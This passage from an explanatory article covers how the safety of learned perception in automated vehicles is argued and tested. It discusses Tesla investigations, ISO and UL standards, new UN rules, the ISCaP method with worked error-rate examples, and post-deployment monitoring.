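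The third investigation is about conditions that affect all of a car's cameras at once. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, and it covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. The agency had identified four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of them killed a pedestrian.

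In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that precedes a possible recall request, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars. The investigation centres on whether the software detects when its cameras' view is impaired and warns the driver in time, which depends on the run-time monitor as much as on the detector. If the monitor identifies glare, the car can slow down or hand over control early, even if the detector cannot find anything in the image.

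The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, use lidar, while Tesla does not. Low sun that blinds a camera affects radar and lidar much less, so adding either one should help in glare. Lidar also helped with blurred camera images in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. It helps less in fog and dust, which affect lidar too.

Four crashes among millions of cars do not give an error rate, partly because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the cars have driven in such conditions. Crash records also leave out errors that drivers correct in time. If the system misses a pedestrian in the fog and the driver brakes, there is no crash to report. An error that drivers usually correct could therefore be common in these cars and appear in the statistics only when a driver fails to react.

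Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have no such driver. The company recently moved the end of their daily service from 10 pm to 11 pm. When asked why they could not run later, Tesla's head, Elon Musk, said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Limiting the hours reduces how often the cars face such low contrast.

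## Safety cases and standards: how the evidence is combined

Simulations, track tests, calculations and crash records each provide part of the evidence on whether a car is safe enough. A *safety case* combines them into one structured argument. It has a main claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city by day", smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each of the smallest claims. Standards set out what the argument must cover, but developers choose most of the numbers.

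### From faults to performance limits

Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to control (C1 to C3). They then add the three numbers. Totals of 7 to 10 correspond to *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels* A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. Lower totals are classed as "quality management" (QM), which requires only ordinary quality control.

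A higher level requires stricter design and testing methods, which help engineers find programming mistakes. The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D. Neither the methods nor the targets limit how often a network misses a pedestrian when the hardware and software both work as built.

A low rating can draw attention away from such errors. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception component mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the function there. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The researchers rate this hazard S2, E2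 and C2, which add up to 6, so it counts only as QM.

Abbaspour and colleagues explain that, under ISO 21448, a hazard needs further assessment if it could injure someone and its controllability rating is above C0 ("controllable in general"), even if the situation is rare. Developers then look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian.

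The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or limit the system's use to make the known ones safe. For instance, once they know that a car can fail to brake for someone wearing reflective strips, as in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's tests, they can add such clothing to their training and test data. Developers can never prove that no unknown hazards remain, so they also need evidence that the remaining risk is low.

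An *acceptance criterion* sets the limit on that risk, and a *validation target* sets what tests must show to demonstrate it. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for choosing the limit:

- The new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces.
- Its safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to people's existing risk of death.

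These principles can conflict. A sign detector that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be as good as current technology can reasonably make it, but still be far too dangerous to control a car by itself.

### What newer standards add for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds to the two older standards, mainly in how it treats data. Developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the data that supports it, and back again. A detector that has to find children half hidden by parked cars, for example, needs enough such cases in its training and test sets. The specification also covers monitoring after release and requires new approval for any modified system before it returns to use.

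UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concentrates on the safety case itself. It lists many topics that the safety case must address and requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for perception:

| Document | Main subject | Limit on perception errors |
|---|---|---|
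| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults | None |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse | Developers derive it for each hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Learned components | Developers derive it |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case | Developers justify their own |

Abbaspour and colleagues still used these editions of the three ISO documents in February 2026.

Two limits in the same requirement can easily imply very different error rates. In one illustrative requirement, the motorway check must be right at least 99% of the time and give no more than one wrong answer per ten hours. If the system checks five times a second, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, so the second limit is far stricter than the first.

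New United Nations rules do not set an error rate either. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and a system for monitoring and reporting after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafting group's co-chair said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

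One of the two texts, now numbered Regulation 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also covers countries that do not, such as the United States and Canada. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected entry into force in January 2027. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026) reported that the Global Technical Regulation was expected to take effect shortly, so the January date probably refers to Regulation 185. A country can enforce the Global Technical Regulation only after writing it into its own rules. In September, a UN working party was still reviewing guidance on interpreting the new rules.

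### From a vehicle-level target to test results

Developers who must derive their own limits need a way to get from crashes per hour to misses per frame. Salay and colleagues provide one in their *Integration Safety Case for Perception* (ISCaP). It starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, assuming that the rest of the car works as designed. Developers then take five steps:

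1. They divide the limit among the hazards found in the car's hazard analysis. For each, they identify a *hazardous misperception pattern*, which is a driving situation together with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. They set some of the limit aside for crashes that fit no pattern.
2. For each pattern, they multiply three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often those errors cause a crash. They also have to show that no other perception errors would cause a crash in that situation.
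3. They separate conditions that make errors more likely, such as crowds, rain or darkness.
4. They work out how the probability of the whole sequence depends on the miss rate in a single frame, which is what most tests measure.
5. They measure that miss rate on frames from the right situation and condition, and add a margin for sampling error.

For the first step, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of American pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The other 0.6% could be a starting point for the crashes that fit no pattern. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do.

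The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The approach lasts up to 55 frames, and it is dangerous if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 of them. The lidar detector, PointPillars, was tested on KITTI scans with a car ahead. A scene counted as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
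| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with safety margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Highest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the last row gives about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. With a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, this is one crash per 5,000 km. The paper's figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ looks much safer because it is for each tenth of a second. It corresponds to one crash in about 126 hours of driving.

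Such a car would be unacceptable, though the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that a stopped car is always present, which is true of few real intersections, and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash.

The calculation also shows where more evidence would help. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because the developers had only 67 crowded test frames and the margin is therefore wide. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured miss rate, the calculated risk would fall almost ninefold without any change to the detector.

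The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues warn is wrong for unusual cars. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. This would add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, too little to notice in a test of this size. But the vehicle would crash in one of every 1,000 approaches, about ten times the calculated limit.

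ISCaP makes it easier to update a safety case when developers retrain the detector. Only the measured miss rates and the results that depend on them change, while the list of hazards and the estimates of how often each situation arises usually stay the same.

### A pedestrian behind parked cars

The same steps work for a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked car (the rates here are invented). The developers allow one collision per 10 million km caused by failing to detect such a pedestrian in time. In their city, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car about once per 10,000 km, or about 1,000 times in that distance. The detector may therefore fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, or 0.1%.

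Next, they work out what counts as failure. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs about 7.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian comes into view 12 metres ahead, the car has 4.5 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.54 seconds. At ten frames per second, the detector has six frames in which to detect her. If it misses her in all six, the car cannot stop in time. The tracker filled in missed detections of the stopped car, but it cannot do so here because it has no earlier record of the pedestrian.

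The developers then measure the miss rate by day and by night:

| | Share of encounters | Missed in one frame | Missed in six frames, if independent | Contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 20% | 0.006% | 0.005% |
| Night | 20% | 40% | 0.410% | 0.082% |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.087% |

The total is just below the 0.1% limit, and nearly all of it comes from failures at night. But if the detector consistently misses one pedestrian in 100, perhaps because of dark clothes against a dark background, the failure rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

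Testing whole encounters avoids assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a six-frame miss would show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The encounters would need to include different people, clothes, parked cars and lighting, in realistic proportions.

The calculation leaves out people who step out too late for the car to stop. Suppose this happens once per 100,000 km, with the pedestrian 6 metres away. Even with perfect perception, the car could then hit 100 people in ten million kilometres, compared with the one collision allowed for missed detections. The planner has to prevent these collisions by slowing the car. At 20 km/h, the car could stop in about 3.9 metres and would avoid all of them. A safety case for perception therefore has to be accompanied by one for the car's speed near places its sensors cannot see into.

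### Seven sources of uncertainty

The example also assumes that the test images, labels and conditions are right. In their earlier framework, Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors that make the output of a learned perception component uncertain. The table applies them to the parked cars:

| Factor | Example | How developers can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the object | Is someone climbing out of a car a pedestrian yet? | Expert review, disagreement between labellers |
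| Coverage of the development data | Few images show children between parked cars | Counts of labelled features, road testing |
| The situation | Only her head shows above the bonnet | Distance, occlusion and lighting |
| The sensors | A distant child covers only a few pixels | Tests with different sensor properties |
| Labelling | Two people disagree about whether a shape is a child | Comparison of their labels |
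| The model | The network relies too much on seeing legs | Measures of the model's uncertainty |
| Conditions in use | The fleet moves to a city with taller parked vehicles | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The factors affect one another. If the definition of a pedestrian is vague, people label images differently and developers don't know which scenes to collect. The definition needs to settle, for example, whether a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman killed in Tempe, counts as a pedestrian.

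The framework is useful as a checklist, but it has no formula for combining the factors into a single error rate. Developers can measure occlusion fairly directly, but can't easily measure how much a missing type of scene adds to the risk. Czarnecki and Salay recommend reassessing the situation, the sensors, the model and the operating conditions once the system is in use.

### Can a measured error rate carry the argument?

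Safety engineers disagree about how far to rely on numbers such as the 0.087% in the example. Supporters of a numerical target argue that without one, nobody can say when a detector is good enough, because a long list of precautions doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also argue that engineers can use numbers to compare hazards and decide where more work would do the most good.

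The opposing view is that such numbers are reliable only for situations like those in the test. A small change in an image can change a network's output, so good results on two similar images do not guarantee a good result on a third. Unknown scenarios have no measured rate, and conditions change after the test. On this view, a safety case should depend mainly on careful development, monitoring and limits on where and when the system operates.

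Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, found that analyses of driverless trains also disagree on the target. One sets requirements from safety integrity level 1 to level 3, depending on the function. In railway standards, these levels range from one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to one per 100 million. The German project safe.trAIn instead considers 1% an appropriate rate for the system to fail when it is needed.

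Comparing the system with a human driver also leaves the target uncertain. Simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours gives a fairly strict target. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study of railway accidents which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. This suggests a much easier target, although better perception could not prevent all the other collisions, because trains need a long distance to stop. Existing driverless metros are a poor comparison too, because they run on protected tracks.

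Relying on process also has problems. Software engineers usually check how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code may contain a hidden fault. Thomas and Conrad point out that processing a single random image can run most of a neural network's code, so this check reveals almost nothing. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but nobody has established what count would show that a pedestrian detector is safe enough.

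One way to combine the two views is to require two separate claims. For example, a driverless warehouse truck might use a learned component to recognise when a person waves it through. The dangerous error is to see a signal that the person did not give. The developers would have to show that:

- this error occurs in fewer than one in N cases, on test data they did not use for development
- they have taken every further precaution whose benefit justifies its cost

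The first claim prevents the developers from releasing a truck that is as safe as they can make it but still too dangerous. The second requires them to make cheap safety improvements even after the truck meets the target. Supporting the first claim can take a lot of data. If N is 10,000 and the developers accept only a 0.01% chance of passing a truck that misses the target, they need about 92,000 independent cases without an error.

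Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. This would show whether a good average hides a weakness in, say, fog on a curved track. However, every set needs enough data, and showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each of 60 sets would take 180,000 error-free tests. Thomas and Conrad also expect a learned component alone to reach only a low level of safety integrity, so most safety-critical uses would need redundancy and monitors.

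A high measured error rate is more conclusive than a low one. A detector that fails in 1% of realistic encounters when the limit is 0.1% is unacceptable, however carefully it was developed. If it fails in 0.05%, the developers still have to show that the test conditions resemble those on the road and will continue to do so. Whether the resemblance continues depends on what happens after release.

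### After deployment

Field monitoring tests the assumptions in the safety case. In the parked-car example, the developers assumed that someone steps out once per 10,000 km, or 100 times in the fleet's first million kilometres. If the fleet instead records 300 encounters, it would have 3,000 in ten million kilometres, and the detector is allowed to fail in only one of them, or 0.033%. Its estimated failure rate of 0.087% is now too high, although the detector has not changed.

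The developers can also re-estimate the miss rate without waiting for a collision. If misses are independent, the detector should miss a pedestrian in all of the first three frames in about 1.9% of encounters, or roughly six of the 300. If the recordings contain 20 such cases, the detector is worse than it appeared in the tests, or its misses tend to come in runs. Either would make the estimate for six frames unreliable.

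The car's own object list is not enough to find these cases. Software can find late detections by searching backwards through a recording from the moment the detector found a person. To find people the detector missed entirely, reviewers need to check a random sample of recordings or compare the recordings with data from another sensor.

When an assumption proves wrong, the quickest response is usually to restrict use. The developers could stop operating at night, which would leave a failure rate of about 0.006% if the daytime estimate is right. They could also limit the car to 20 km/h beside parked cars after dark. The detector would then have 15 frames instead of six to find a pedestrian 12 metres away, though this would not help if it missed the pedestrian in every frame.

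Retraining takes longer and can introduce new errors. Before lifting the restriction, developers need to repeat the tests for every hazard, including those the update was not meant to affect. They also need fresh test data, because a detector repeatedly adjusted to pass the same test will look better than it is.
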